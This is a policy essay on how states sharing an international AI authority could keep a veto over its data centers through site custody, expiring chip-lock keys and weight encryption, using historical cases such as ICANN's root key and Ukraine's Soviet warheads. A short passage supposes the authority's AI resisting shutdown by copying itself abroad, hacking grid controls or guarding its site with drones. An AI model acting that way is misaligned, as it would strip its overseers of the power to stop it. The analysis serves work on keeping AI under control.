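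In the basic design, a few major states or blocs act as "approvers", and the chips accept new rules only if all the approvers have signed them. Each set of rules expires, perhaps after one month in early versions and three months in later ones. An onboard clock tracks the time, and the chip locks if its owner hasn't installed a new set before the old one expires.

An approver could then halt every chip in the world by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would prevent this by letting some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the old rules. But a lone approver could then block only new rules, not work that the old rules allow. A lone host can still cut the power to its own site, even if the majority objects.

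Aarne and Petrie also consider leaving the full veto in place, on the grounds that AI development could endanger everyone and should have the consent of all the main parties. A veto would be easier to accept if it covered only the chips used for AI research. Chips running finished models, especially in critical services, could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules that allowed only that work. They expect this fallback to be very hard to build at first.

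Rival blocs might suspect each other of hiding a back door in the locks. To guard against this, each chip could have two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock whenever their outputs differ. One state could still secretly find a way around the locks on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign new rules, and if the others couldn't extend the old ones, their chips would lock while its own kept running.

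A simple model in the same paper shows why this matters. Two rival states have agreed to restrain their AI development, and each is tempted to break out and race. Let *W* be the value of winning the race compared with keeping the agreement, *d* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and *p* the chance that the first state to break out wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing counts as zero. Breaking out pays if

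W × (1 − d) × p > 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, a state gains by breaking out only if *p* is above

1 / (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74

Under an agreement that relies on inspection, the other state can start racing as soon as it detects the violation, so *p* stays fairly close to one half. Locks give the cheat a longer lead because the other state must first unlock its own chips. Aarne and Petrie conclude that inspection would probably make an agreement more stable than locks would. Custody is less exposed to this kind of failure than locks are, since no single software flaw disables every host's circuit breakers.

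### A key that members use once and a key they have to renew

A key gives a member a continuing veto only if the machines keep requiring it. In Forethought's proposal, the founders would lose their veto over a model once they had decrypted its weights and someone had kept a readable copy, unless the chips required fresh permission at regular intervals.

Suppose a training run takes 100 days and the chips need permission from six of the nine founders every 30 days, starting on day 0. On day 40, four founders learn something alarming about the model and decide to refuse. The chips stop on day 60, when the permission given on day 30 runs out, with 60 percent of the training done. If the founders had used a key only on day 0, the run would have finished.

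In this case, the refusal took 20 days to stop the run. The delay could be anything up to 30 days, and would average 15 if the alarm were equally likely to come on any day. A power cut would stop the same run within about two days at a site with that much diesel, so a 30-day permission is too slow for an emergency.

A shorter period makes the veto faster but creates more chances for an accident. Suppose that each renewal has a 0.5 percent chance of failing by mistake, perhaps because of a software fault or because too few governments sign in time. With twelve renewals a year, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown is

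1 − 0.995¹² ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percent. With daily renewals it is

1 − 0.995³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.84

or 84 percent. Daily renewal would have to be far more reliable than this, and probably automatic, in which case a government would have to step in to stop it.

A kill switch could act within seconds, but its signal has to reach the chips, and anyone holding the site could block it by unplugging a cable. Operating permission that expires doesn't have this weakness, because chips that are cut off still stop when their permission runs out. Members could use both, with the switch for emergencies and the expiry as a backup if someone blocks the signal.

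The authority could make any key useless by redesigning the system, for instance by switching to chips without the lock. But Aarne and Petrie expect such a redesign to take long enough for other states to react.

### How a host can lose its veto

The easiest way for the authority to weaken a host is to build its next data centers elsewhere. If the authority's compute grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's does, a host that started with 6.25 percent of it and got no new machines would have 1.9 percent after a year and 0.6 percent after two, even though it still controlled every chip it had at the start.

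The authority could also move existing work away from a host. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that runs a supercomputer for national weather services, has done this, though for ordinary technical reasons. It installed its first supercomputer in Reading, England, in 1978. By 2017 it wanted to increase its computing capacity tenfold by 2020, but it couldn't expand its Reading data center enough to house the machines (ECMWF, 2017).

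ECMWF received seven bids from member states and chose Italy's as the best on 1 March 2017. Finland's was the backup, according to BBC News' *Weather supercomputing ‘heads to Italy’*. The member states approved Bologna that June and expected the building by 2019, as ECMWF (2017) announced. Construction did not begin until December 2018. The new computers arrived in the summer of 2021 and ran in parallel with the old ones in Reading, according to ECMWF (2021).

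ECMWF moved its forecasting to Bologna on 18 October 2022, more than five and a half years after choosing the Italian bid. Lorries carried almost 30,000 data tapes from Reading that autumn, and the archive stayed open throughout for the most important work, according to DellAcqua, Fuentes and colleagues in *One year of operational service in Bologna*.

Until October 2022, Britain could have stopped these forecasts by cutting the power in Reading. ECMWF wasn't trying to escape British control, and it didn't cite any quarrel with Britain when it explained the move. Members of an AI authority might therefore find it hard to tell whether a move had a technical or political purpose, especially since a power shortage is a good reason to leave a site.

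Britain also kept some influence, because the headquarters stayed in Reading with its staff, some of whom access the Bologna machines remotely. In Bologna, the regional government of Emilia-Romagna owns the building and provides site security, while ECMWF runs everything inside. Different governments can therefore end up with custody of the machines, control of entry to the site and access to the operators.

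A host would have years to respond to a move this slow. An AI authority could probably move faster, since a 100-megawatt data center takes about two years to build in the quickest countries. If the authority already had spare machines elsewhere, it would only have to send the model to them over a cable. The host would lose most of its leverage within an hour, even though it still had the building and the chips.

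The authority could also stay where it is and make the site harder to shut down, for example with its own power plant or guards. Even a few soldiers from a great power would protect the site better than the authority's own guards, because a host that fought them would risk war with that power. Turkey, for instance, never searched the American facilities at Incirlik.

In the long run, the authority's own AI might be the best defence against a shutdown. It might spot the preparations and copy its work abroad in time, or break into the grid company's control system to keep the breakers closed. A crew could still open them by hand, unless the AI also controlled drones that guarded the site. All of this is speculative, but members would most need a veto over an AI that could defeat armies, and that AI would also be the best at resisting a veto. It might be just as good at finding flaws in the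 locks on the chips.

### The internet's root key sits in a safe

Keys depend on custody too, because someone has to keep them somewhere. One example is the internet's root signing key. When a computer looks up a website's numerical address, a system called DNSSEC lets it check digital signatures to make sure nobody has forged the answer. The chain of signatures starts with the root key, which the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit, looks after through a unit called IANA.

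IANA keeps the root key inside tamper-resistant devices in safes at a facility in El Segundo, California, and has a complete replica of the facility in Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, IANA staff and trusted volunteers from around the world meet at one of the sites for a signing ceremony. Each site has seven volunteers who hold the physical keys to deposit boxes containing smart cards. At least three of them have to take part before the staff can switch on a device and use the root key.

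ICANN's signing ceremonies are a working example of permission that has to be renewed. Each one normally produces signatures that cover three months and then expire, and ICANN holds it about a quarter before they are needed. According to Domain Incite (2020), DNSSEC checks would have started failing in July 2020 without another ceremony that spring, and anyone relying on them might have been unable to reach the signed parts of the internet.

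On 11 February 2020, the day before a root key signing ceremony in El Segundo, staff found that a security mechanism on one of the safes was broken. IANA promised that service would continue and that the ceremony could move to Virginia if necessary (*Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). A locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock, The Register (2020) reports. The safe was open by 15 February, and Davies (2020), who heads IANA, scheduled the ceremony for midnight UTC that night, about three days late.

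Internet users had no reason to notice the delay that week, because the permission was valid for much longer than the repair took and there was a second site. If the permission had needed daily renewal, a three-day delay would have caused an outage.

The pandemic caused a bigger problem two months later, because the volunteers couldn't travel. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) describes how four of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff, who stood in for them at the April ceremony. To be safe, the staff produced signatures covering nine months instead of three.

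ICANN had good reasons for doing this, and its board approved the plan. But the volunteers exist partly to stop the staff from using the key alone, and they had given the staff their keys. An AI authority could make the same request in a crisis. If members agreed to sign 270 days ahead instead of 30, they would have no veto over the chips for most of a year.

Both of ICANN's sites are also in the United States. The volunteers come from many countries, but American police could close both buildings and prevent every ceremony. Members of an AI authority could avoid this by keeping their key shares in their own countries and signing from there.

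### Two keys for a missile

Britain and the United States once combined custody with keys to control nuclear missiles. Under an agreement signed on 22 February 1958, the United States supplied 60 Thor missiles, which the Royal Air Force operated from bases in England, while American officers kept custody of the warheads. Two days after the signing, the defence minister, Duncan Sandys, assured Parliament that nobody could launch the missiles unless both governments decided to (Hansard, 1958).

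Each launch needed two physical keys. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) explains that a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The officers took their orders through separate national channels, so either government could prevent a nuclear strike by withholding its order.

The original plan gave the Americans more control, because they would store the warheads away from the missiles. But getting a missile ready would take 57 hours if its warhead was at the Lakenheath air base and 24 hours if it was at one of the main Thor bases, compared with 15 minutes if the warhead was already fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 it was decided to fit the warheads permanently.

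The United States still claimed custody of them, but an adviser's note to the US Secretary of State conceded that "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". Members of an AI authority might face similar pressure to give up a slow but solid safeguard if they feared a rival was about to overtake them.

The American key was less secure than it looked. In 1960, a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then fixed the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the two-key system was "a game we all played", apparently to improve it.

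Twigge and Scott think British crews might just have been able to arm the missiles on their own in a crisis, although nothing suggests that any crew considered it. They find it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, since only one American took part in each launch. The two governments formally had equal vetoes, but Britain's was harder to override because, as the host, its people ran the site.

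The arrangement ended without either veto being tested. Britain decided in July 1962 that Thor cost too much for a weapon that would probably not survive a first strike, and the last missiles came off duty in August 1963.

An AI authority could copy the Thor arrangement by letting the host control the electricity while members abroad controlled a code that the chips needed every 30 days. If the host seized the site, the chips would stop working within 30 days, and foreign members could not keep the site running against the host's will. Withholding power or the code would do more harm than refusing to launch a Thor missile, because a missile can deter an attack without being used, while an idle data center loses money and leaves its users without service.

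### Comparing the two

Custody is the better veto in an emergency and against an authority that might tamper with its own systems. Keys are better for members without a data center and for restraining the largest host. The table is based on keys that members have to renew every 30 days, because a key they use only once gives them no lasting veto.

| | Custody of a site | Renewable key | Which is stronger? |
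|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Machines on the host's territory | Every machine that needs the key, in any country | Key |
| Speed | Hours with soldiers; about two days with a power cut, longer if the site has its own power plant | Up to 30 days | Custody |
| Precision | Usually the whole site | One model or training run, if the locks can tell them apart | Key |
| Visibility | Anyone can see who hosts a site and whether police have closed it | Others can't see whether a share still works without a test | Custody |
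| Ways around | Moving work or new investment, on-site power, guards, spare capacity, defence by AI | Flaws in the locks, chips without locks, permission signed far ahead | Custody against a quick technical change; neither against years of preparation |
| Accidental loss | A host can hardly mislay a building, and a mistaken shutdown stops one site | Holders can lose their shares, and a missed renewal can stop every site | Custody |
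| Who can hold it | Host states only | Any member | Key |

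## If a host seizes the machines, can it run them?

A host state that seizes a data center might want the authority's trained models, the chips, or both. If it got a readable copy of a model, it could use it anywhere, even after giving the building back. It couldn't copy the chips, but ordinary AI chips will run any model for whoever has them.

### How the authority could protect its models

The authority can encrypt the weights before storing them, so that soldiers who carry off the drives get only unreadable files. A typical key is 256 bits long and has about 10^77 possible values. If a seized site had 60,000 chips and each tried a billion keys a second, trying them all would take about 10^63 seconds, whereas the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. A host therefore has to get the key, or get the weights while a machine has them in readable form.

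The authority can also control which machines receive the key. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each secure chip. When a server starts, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of the server's software and signs it with this secret, a step called attestation. A key server in another country sends the key only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches approved software. If the host had loaded software that copies the weights, the fingerprint would not match and the key server would not send the key. The authority could also stop sending keys to the site as soon as it learned of the seizure.

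Machines that are already running when the soldiers arrive are harder to protect, because a chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Some chips already on sale, including Nvidia's H100, offer a version of confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the rest of the server can't read. But the host might not need to read the weights if it could send the model questions, as any user does. To prevent that, the authority's software would have to reject requests from anyone it hasn't authorized, and the keys would have to expire.

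Finally, sensors in a sealed case around the chip could erase the key if somebody opened the case. Erasing the key takes a fraction of a second and leaves the encrypted weights useless on that machine. A false alarm would do little harm, since the authority could check the machine and send the key again.

Cutting the power also clears keys from a server's working memory, so a host that only wants to stop the authority can do so without exposing the model.

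### If a protection fails

If all the protections hold, the host has a building, some unreadable files and a lot of chips. If one protection fails, what the host could get depends on which one.

| Protection that fails | What the host could get |
|---|---|
| Encrypted storage, because someone leaks the key | The whole model, permanently |
| Attestation | The key, if the key server is still sending keys to the site |
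| Protection during use | The weights on running machines, until the power goes off or the keys expire |
| Erasure on tampering | More time to examine the hardware, but not yet the weights |

The worst case is a leaked key, which the host might get by bribing or threatening an engineer. Splitting the key among several countries makes this harder. Changing the key afterwards does not help once the host has decrypted the data.

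Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, recommend combining safeguards so that one makes up for the weaknesses of another. They are writing about how states could check one another's computing, but the same reasoning applies to protecting weights. Suppose a host must defeat three protections and has a 10 percent chance with each. If the chances are independent, it succeeds with probability

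0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one time in a thousand. But if all three depend on the same secret inside the same chip, a host that extracts the secret defeats them together, and its chance is back to 10 percent. Layers of protection are worth much less when one company builds them all into one product.

In 2025, academic researchers found that someone with physical possession of a server can weaken some of the hardware protections then on sale. Intel and AMD, which make some of these products, replied that they had not designed them to withstand such attacks.

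That answer is reasonable for a company that rents computers in a guarded building, but an authority has to plan for soldiers who control the building. Aarne and Petrie note that commercial designers generally prepare for weaker attackers than governments, and that the rush to release new chips leaves less time to test their security. Buyers also have difficulty judging how secure a chip is. Physical defences are especially hard to assess, because engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program does what it should but have no comparable method for a sealed case.

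They suggest that rival blocs build the cases for each other's chips, or put one bloc's case inside another's. An authority could adapt this by never letting a host design the cases used on its own territory, since the designer would know their weak points. This works less well for the security processor inside the case, because the bloc that designed it could hide a flaw that let it restrict the other bloc's chips. In their example, duplicating components might raise the cost of security from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

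The authority could also keep its most dangerous model out of countries it doesn't trust. This would prevent their governments from stealing the model from a local site, at the expense of their power to stop it by closing that site.

### Chips that will run anything

An AI chip can run any model that fits in its memory, whereas a nuclear warhead has one use and gives little military power to a government that seizes it but can't set it off. The host may have its own models, and it can download others that their developers have released openly. One of these is OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, the small model that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks, and a host can run it without any of the authority's secrets.

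It does still need some ordinary things:

- **Drivers and firmware.** Drivers let a computer's operating system use the chips, and firmware is the basic software stored on the devices themselves. Both are normally on the machines already. The maker could refuse updates, but the old versions would go on working.
- **Network configuration.** The host needs passwords and settings to make thousands of servers work together. If the departing staff erase them, new engineers have to set up the network again. A server with eight chips can run many models by itself in the meantime.
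- **Spare parts.** The host can take parts from broken servers or buy them through other countries.
- **Skilled staff.** This could be the main obstacle for a small country if the authority employed mostly foreigners. A country with its own cloud companies would have plenty of candidates.
- **Power and cooling.** The host controls the grid, though it has to repair anything that it or the departing staff damaged.

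Running finished models is the quickest use. A 100-megawatt site could power about 60,000 H100 chips, enough for thousands of copies of a large model. Training a new model would take longer. Suppose the chips reach 40 percent of their top speed of 10^15 operations a second. A run of 10^27 operations, the size at which Forethought's draft treaty would require approval, would then take

10^27 / (60,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 4.2 × 10^7 seconds

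or about 16 months. The other members would have time to respond before such a run finished, but they might have only days before the host put existing models to work.

### The aircraft that Russia kept

Russia's seizure of foreign-owned airliners in 2022 shows how long a country can use complicated machines without their makers' help. After Russia invaded Ukraine that February, sanctions cut off most of its supply of aircraft and parts, and foreign leasing companies tried to recover their planes. Russian airlines had 515 jets leased from abroad, according to Aviación al Día's *Russia says 78 of its aircraft have been seized abroad* (2022). A new law let the airlines put leased planes on Russia's register.

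Russia's transport minister reported in March 2022 that almost 800 aircraft were on that register and that the country had lost 78 abroad. He later said Russia had kept over 800 Western-owned aircraft and lost 76, according to AVweb's *Russia Seized 10 Times More Airliners Than It Lost To Sanctions*. Aviation Week's *Russia Has Seized 222 Leased Aircraft, Analysis Shows* gives a much lower count of leased planes. It adds that airlines moved most of the leased planes that owners had failed to recover to domestic routes, where repossession was less likely. Seized chips would be even harder to repossess, because they could serve users abroad without leaving the country.

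The sanctions banned maintenance and even spoken technical advice. Russian airlines got around them by importing parts through other countries and stripping some planes to repair others. In November 2022, an American navigation part with a declared value of more than $250,000 arrived for a Ural Airlines Airbus A320 that had been idle for three days. The plane took off for Moscow a week later, according to Cyprus Mail's *How Russia keeps its fleet of Western jets in the air* (2023).

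That article reports a Reuters analysis of customs records, which found that at least $1.2 billion of parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023. Spread over 800 aircraft, this comes to

$1.2 billion / 800 = $1.5 million

per plane in 14 months. The suppliers were in China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Moldova, Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Airlines Import $1.2Bln Worth of Western Parts Despite Sanctions* (2023). The real total was probably higher, because Reuters counted only direct shipments to airlines and their maintenance units.

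The trade continued for years. *Russia Has Imported 1Bln Euros in Sanctioned Aircraft Parts Since 2022* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that the Finnish broadcaster Yle found a network of 360 companies. Yle's minimum of €1 billion is no larger than Reuters' figure, even though it covers a longer period, so customs data evidently give only a rough idea of the cost.

Nobody has published a reliable count of how many of the planes kept flying. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) reports 817 foreign-made passenger planes in Russia in April 2022. Stripping planes for parts had probably involved 25 to 30 percent of the whole fleet, though the outlet had no precise data. This suggests most planes stayed in service. An analyst said stripping slowed in 2023 as imports grew.

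Safety seems to have declined. At least 72 of the 817 planes had malfunctioned after unauthorised companies repaired them with parts of unknown origin. Foreign-made planes accounted for about 60 percent of all incidents in the first eight months of 2023, up from at most 40 percent in earlier years. The true number may be higher. Re: Russia reports that a former pilot described repeated engine incidents on one Boeing 737 that never appeared in official records.

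Russia had two advantages that a host might lack, since its airlines already employed the pilots and mechanics and the planes needed no code from abroad. But a data center can cope with failures far better than an airliner can, since its software works around broken chips. Suppose 9 percent of the chips failed each year and the host could replace none of them. After three years it would still have

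0.91³ ≈ 0.75

or three quarters of the original number. An embargo on parts would therefore probably do little in the first year, which is when the other members would most want to stop the host.

### Making a chip more like a warhead

If the chips needed fresh permission every 30 days, a host that seized them would soon have to defeat their locks.

Aarne and Petrie note that developing AI on tampered chips requires compromising a large number of them. If a technician needed two days per chip, a team of 200 would take 600 days to get through a site with 60,000 chips. But a host could steal a whole model by reading the weights once from a small group of servers. Locks that work chip by chip may therefore protect hardware better than they protect models. The locks would fail much faster if the host found a software flaw that unlocked every chip at once.

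No government has seized locked AI chips on this scale. The nearest comparison is Ukraine, which had Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after 1991 without the codes to launch them.

### The warheads in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with 130 SS-19 missiles carrying six warheads each and 46 SS-24 missiles carrying ten. That makes

130 × 6 + 46 × 10 = 1,240

warheads on missiles that could reach the United States. It also had 44 long-range bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, although counts of these vary, according to Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*. Only Russia and the United States had larger arsenals.

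The former Soviet republics put these weapons under a joint command, but the Russian president and the joint commander in Moscow had the power to launch them. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) explains that the leaders of the four republics with nuclear weapons were meant to decide together over a special telephone line. Ukraine could take part in the decision but could not launch the weapons by itself.

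Ukraine also had trouble ensuring that it could prevent a launch. President Leonid Kravchuk worried that Moscow might fire missiles from Ukraine and that Ukrainians would suffer the retaliation. In April 1992, the head of a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems told him that Ukraine could not add a "blocking button" without Russia's agreement. Kravchuk instead arranged to exchange codes with the general commanding the missiles. The arrangement apparently involved no technical lock, so it worked only if the general consulted him before obeying Moscow.

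Stopping a machine is usually easier than using it. A large training run takes months, for example, and a host can cut the power at any point. Missiles are an exception because a launch takes minutes, which leaves a government that learns of one almost no time to send in troops.

The Ukrainian politician Yuri Kostenko told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that "Russia has the launch button, but it cannot remove the weapons" without military force. Ukraine's custody depended on which government the soldiers obeyed. According to Budjeryn, the guards at the main warhead stores had sworn loyalty to Ukraine by mid-1993, but the top missile commanders remained under their Soviet oath until early 1994.

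### How long independent control would have taken

Sinovets and Budjeryn cite estimates that Ukraine would have needed 6 to 18 months to be able to launch the weapons itself. TIME reported that senior Russian officers expected Ukraine to need six months to a year to break the codes, and that Ukraine was especially interested in cruise missiles and bombs. Russia wanted the warheads back, so the officers had a reason to raise the alarm. Reports that Ukraine tried to interfere with the control system in 1993 are also hard to confirm.

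Ukraine was unusually well placed to defeat the locks because its factories had built many of the weapons. One made the SS-24s, and another made devices that blocked unauthorised access to Soviet missiles. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command systems, thought the cruise missiles' locks would only buy time. By the same reasoning, a country that makes AI chips, or the equipment to produce them, would be a more dangerous host than one that has only bought chips.

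Even if Ukraine had been able to launch the missiles it inherited from the Soviet Union, they were poorly suited to use against Russia. The SS-24s had a minimum range of 2,700 kilometres, too long to hit targets in European Russia. The SS-19s could have reached Moscow, but they used toxic, corrosive fuel and their service life was due to end in 1998. A host that seized AI chips could adapt them to its own purposes by loading different software.

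Ukraine also relied on Russia to maintain the warheads, and emergency work had to take place at the manufacturer's site, according to the Moscow journal Russia in Global Affairs. The maintenance then stopped. TIME blamed Ukraine for keeping Russian engineers away from the missiles, but the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Warheads Risk Catastrophe, Russian Says* reported that the Russian government had ended the maintenance. Military observers quoted in that article said Ukraine's military did not know how to keep the weapons at full strength.

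A lasting nuclear force would have taken longer and cost more. Ukraine's space agency estimated in 1993 that new guidance for the SS-24s, a uranium enrichment plant and a warhead factory would cost $3 billion. The foreign ministry expected the warheads to reach the end of their service life within 5 to 10 years, after which reprocessing the nuclear material would cost $400–500 million a year. The Kyiv Independent cites a 1990s estimate that Ukraine could have restored its nuclear potential in five to seven years. The shorter figure of 6 to 18 months covers only launch control over weapons that already existed.

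Ukraine could not use the weapons when it inherited them, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group, emphasises, but the estimates concern what Ukraine could have learned to do. Nobody tested those estimates, because Ukraine never seriously tried to take control of the weapons. Its military chief said the general staff had no orders to prepare options for doing so, and both Kravchuk and Kostenko later said the government had never seriously considered it.

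The last warheads left Ukraine in May 1996, nearly five years after independence, so they had stayed longer than the 6 to 18 months Ukraine might have needed to launch them. The codes delayed Ukraine, but the weapons left because it chose to give them up in return for reactor fuel and security assurances. Locks on AI chips would likewise give the other members time to recover the site or reach a settlement, but might be of little use if the members did neither.

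### After a day, a month and a year

The table assumes that a host seizes a 100-megawatt site and expels the staff, and that the authority immediately stops sending keys. Most of the evidence is about aircraft and missiles, so applying it to chips takes some guesswork.

| Time since seizure | What the host could probably do | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | Keep the building and the power on; run open models on a few unlocked servers | Anyone can download open models, and one server can run many of them | New staff would need more than a day to get most of the machines working |
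| A month | Run open models on most unlocked chips; locked chips have stopped | Russian airlines returned planes to service with imported parts | A capable country could rebuild the network in a few weeks |
| A year | Be most of the way through a very large training run on unlocked chips; perhaps defeat some locks | Estimates of 6 to 18 months for Ukraine; research on physical attacks | Locks on chips might last a shorter or longer time than those on missiles |

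The authority's models are most at risk in the first hours after a seizure, while some machines still have readable weights. If the keys disappear before the host copies them or the weights, the encrypted files should be useless to it, even after a year. Locked chips, however, become less secure the longer the host has them, because its engineers can keep looking for a weakness.

Locking the chips and encrypting the models makes a physical veto safer for the other members without weakening it, because the host can still cut the electricity just as easily.

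The veto is safer only while using the machines remains much harder than stopping them. If the chips were unlocked, the other members would not have the year or more that the 1946 plan relied on. Better open models would make those chips more useful to a host from the first day, even if the authority's own weights stayed secret. Seizing the chips would be a smaller threat if the authority's best model were far ahead of anything the host could download.

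A host that seized more machines could also finish a run sooner. If the United States took over 5 gigawatts of the authority's data centers, it would have about 3 million H100s. If it could use them all together, the run that takes 16 months at a 100-megawatt site would take about ten days. Locks on the chips would therefore be most useful in the country with the most machines, which is also where the authority would have the most trouble getting them accepted.

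## What would keep a host from capturing its site or holding the others to ransom?

A host state could use its control of a data center for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. In one form of host-state capture, it might seize the site and use the chips itself, which is worthwhile only if it can run them. In another, it might leave the machines alone but threaten to cut their power unless the other members lifted a tariff or paid more rent. That threat requires only the ability to stop the machines.

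A host could cut power to its data center because it fears the AI or because it wants to win a trade dispute. The act is the same, so members can't use technology to remove a host's power to blackmail them without also removing its veto. They have a better chance of making a seized site useless to the host.

The people who seize a site might not be the government that signed the treaty. In the Turkish coup attempt of 2016, the plotters refuelled their jets with a tanker plane from Incirlik air base. A faction like that, or a new government that never wanted the treaty, may care little about what the country would lose.

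### When a seizure pays

Let *p* be the chance that the host gets the machines to work for it, and *V* the value of that work. Let *L* be the value of the authority's services that the host would lose, and *S* the cost of penalties such as sanctions. Seizing the site pays when

p × V > L + S

In a hypothetical example, all the authority's computing is worth 100 points a year and the nine founders share the benefits equally, so each receives 11.1 points. A host that seizes its site loses those services and another 10 points from sanctions, for a total loss of 21.1 points.

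Under the split used earlier, a small host has 6.25 percent of the compute. Its machines are worth 6.25 points a year, so it would lose by seizing them even if it were certain to get them running. The United States, which would host half of the compute in Forethought's proposal, would gain if its chance of success was above

21.1 / 50 ≈ 0.42

The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Who seizes the site | Value if it succeeds | What it gives up | Chance of success needed |
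|---|---|---|---|
| Small host | 6.25 | 21.1 | Never pays |
| Small host that also gets a readable copy of the best model | 60 | 21.1 | 35% |
| Faction in a small host that bears little of the country's loss | 6.25 | 2 | 32% |
| United States | 50 | 21.1 | 42% |
| United States, if it receives half of all services | 50 | 60 | Never pays |
| The same, if having sole control doubles the machines' value | 100 | 60 | 60% |

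A small host poses little danger mainly because it holds a small share of the machines, and a readable copy of the model would remove that protection. Encrypting the model therefore makes a seizure less likely to succeed and keeps what the host would gain in proportion to the number of chips it seizes.

The largest host is the hardest to deter. It has the most to gain, and the United States also has chip designers and cloud companies that would improve its chances of getting the machines to work. To make a seizure unprofitable even if it was sure to succeed, the other eight founders would need penalties worth at least

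50 − 11.1 = 38.9 points

or nearly four times the sanctions assumed here. They would have to impose these on their biggest partner just after losing half of their machines. Giving the United States a larger share of the services would deter it more cheaply, as long as it didn't value sole control much more than shared use. In a race for military advantage, it probably would.

### When a threat works

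Suppose a small host demands a concession and threatens to shut its site. The others can expel it and share what is left. The eight remaining members would then divide 93.75 points, or 11.7 each, slightly more than they had before. The host would lose 11.1 points by carrying out its threat, so the others could safely refuse.

If the United States made the same threat, the other eight would be left with 50 points, or 6.25 each. That is a little over half of what they had, so they would have good reason to give in.

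A small host would have more leverage if it waited until the authority needed nearly all its machines at once. It would have more still if each site held a part of the model that no other site had. New Zealand could then stop all 100 points of work while losing only 11.1 itself. Making every site indispensable therefore gives each host the strongest possible veto and the most power to blackmail the others.

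### What existing agreements promise

Countries already host valuable property for international bodies and for one another, under agreements that say what the host may do.

The IAEA owns a store of low-enriched uranium, the basic ingredient of reactor fuel, in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan operates the store, and member states can turn to it if they can't get fuel elsewhere, as the IAEA announced when it signed the agreement with Kazakhstan in 2015. The store held 90 tonnes in 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation* (2023). The French text of the agreement, the IAEA's *Accord entre l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique et le gouvernement de la République du Kazakhstan* (2017), contains the terms.

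Estonia keeps government data on its own equipment in a data center in Luxembourg. People call this a data embassy, although it isn't legally an embassy. Luxembourg's bill to approve the agreement between the two countries, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), includes the agreement's text.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a European Union body, buys supercomputers and places them with national computing centers. Under a board decision (EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, 2024), it owns the machines built for AI, and the national centers operate them. The draft *Hosting Agreement* (EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, 2022) sets out each side's duties for the mid-range machines, which the Undertaking owns jointly with the countries involved.

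| | IAEA fuel bank | Estonia's data embassy | EuroHPC mid-range machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inviolability | No entry without the IAEA's consent, except for inspections, the operator's work and emergencies; no confiscation | No entry without Estonia's approval, which Luxembourg may presume in a dangerous emergency; no search or requisition | No such clause; the host's staff run the machine |
| Power supply | The host pays for it and must give the site the same priority as essential government bodies | No clause on electricity; the host provides premises in full working condition | The host provides power and cooling |
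| Security | The host's police guard the site; the IAEA may add locks, seals and equipment against seizure by force | The host protects the site as well as it protects its own | The host secures the machine and the building |
| Ending | Ten-year terms that renew unless one side gives a year's notice; also a year after notice of a serious breach | Either side, with 24 months' notice | The owner may leave if the host doesn't remedy a serious breach within 60 days |

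In all three cases, the host guards the site and provides the building's services. The owners have legal rights but depend on the host to respect them.

The clause on electricity would matter much more for an AI authority than it does for the fuel bank, because a data center can't work without power, while uranium can sit in its cylinders through a power cut. If a treaty obliged each host to supply electricity as reliably as it supplies its own ministries, a host that cut the power to exercise its physical veto would break the treaty.

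The emergency exception could preserve some of the veto. Kazakhstan may enter the fuel bank without consent if a danger, or the threat of one, calls for immediate action, and the operator must then report the entry. The agreement doesn't say who decides whether there is a danger. A host might claim that a model trying to copy itself abroad was an emergency, and the authority might answer that the host was inventing an excuse to enter. Members would have to agree in advance how much evidence a host needs to enter without consent.

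Courts would probably be too slow to settle such an argument. Disputes over the fuel bank go to three arbitrators. Once one side has named its arbitrator, the other has six months to name its own, and the two arbitrators then have another six months to choose a third. After that, the president of the International Court of Justice can appoint any missing arbitrator. Forming the tribunal could therefore take a year, by which time a host with unlocked chips might be most of the way through a very large training run.

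### Why these hosts have little reason to cheat

The uranium in the IAEA's fuel bank would be worth little to Kazakhstan, which mines more uranium than any other country. It is enriched to no more than 4.95 percent, far below what a bomb normally needs. Luxembourg would gain little from Estonia's records and could lose a lot of business, since its government told parliament it wanted the country to become a center of digital trust. In the rule above, *V* is small in both cases. An authority's chips would be far more tempting, so the peaceful record of these agreements is weak evidence that a similar treaty would protect the chips.

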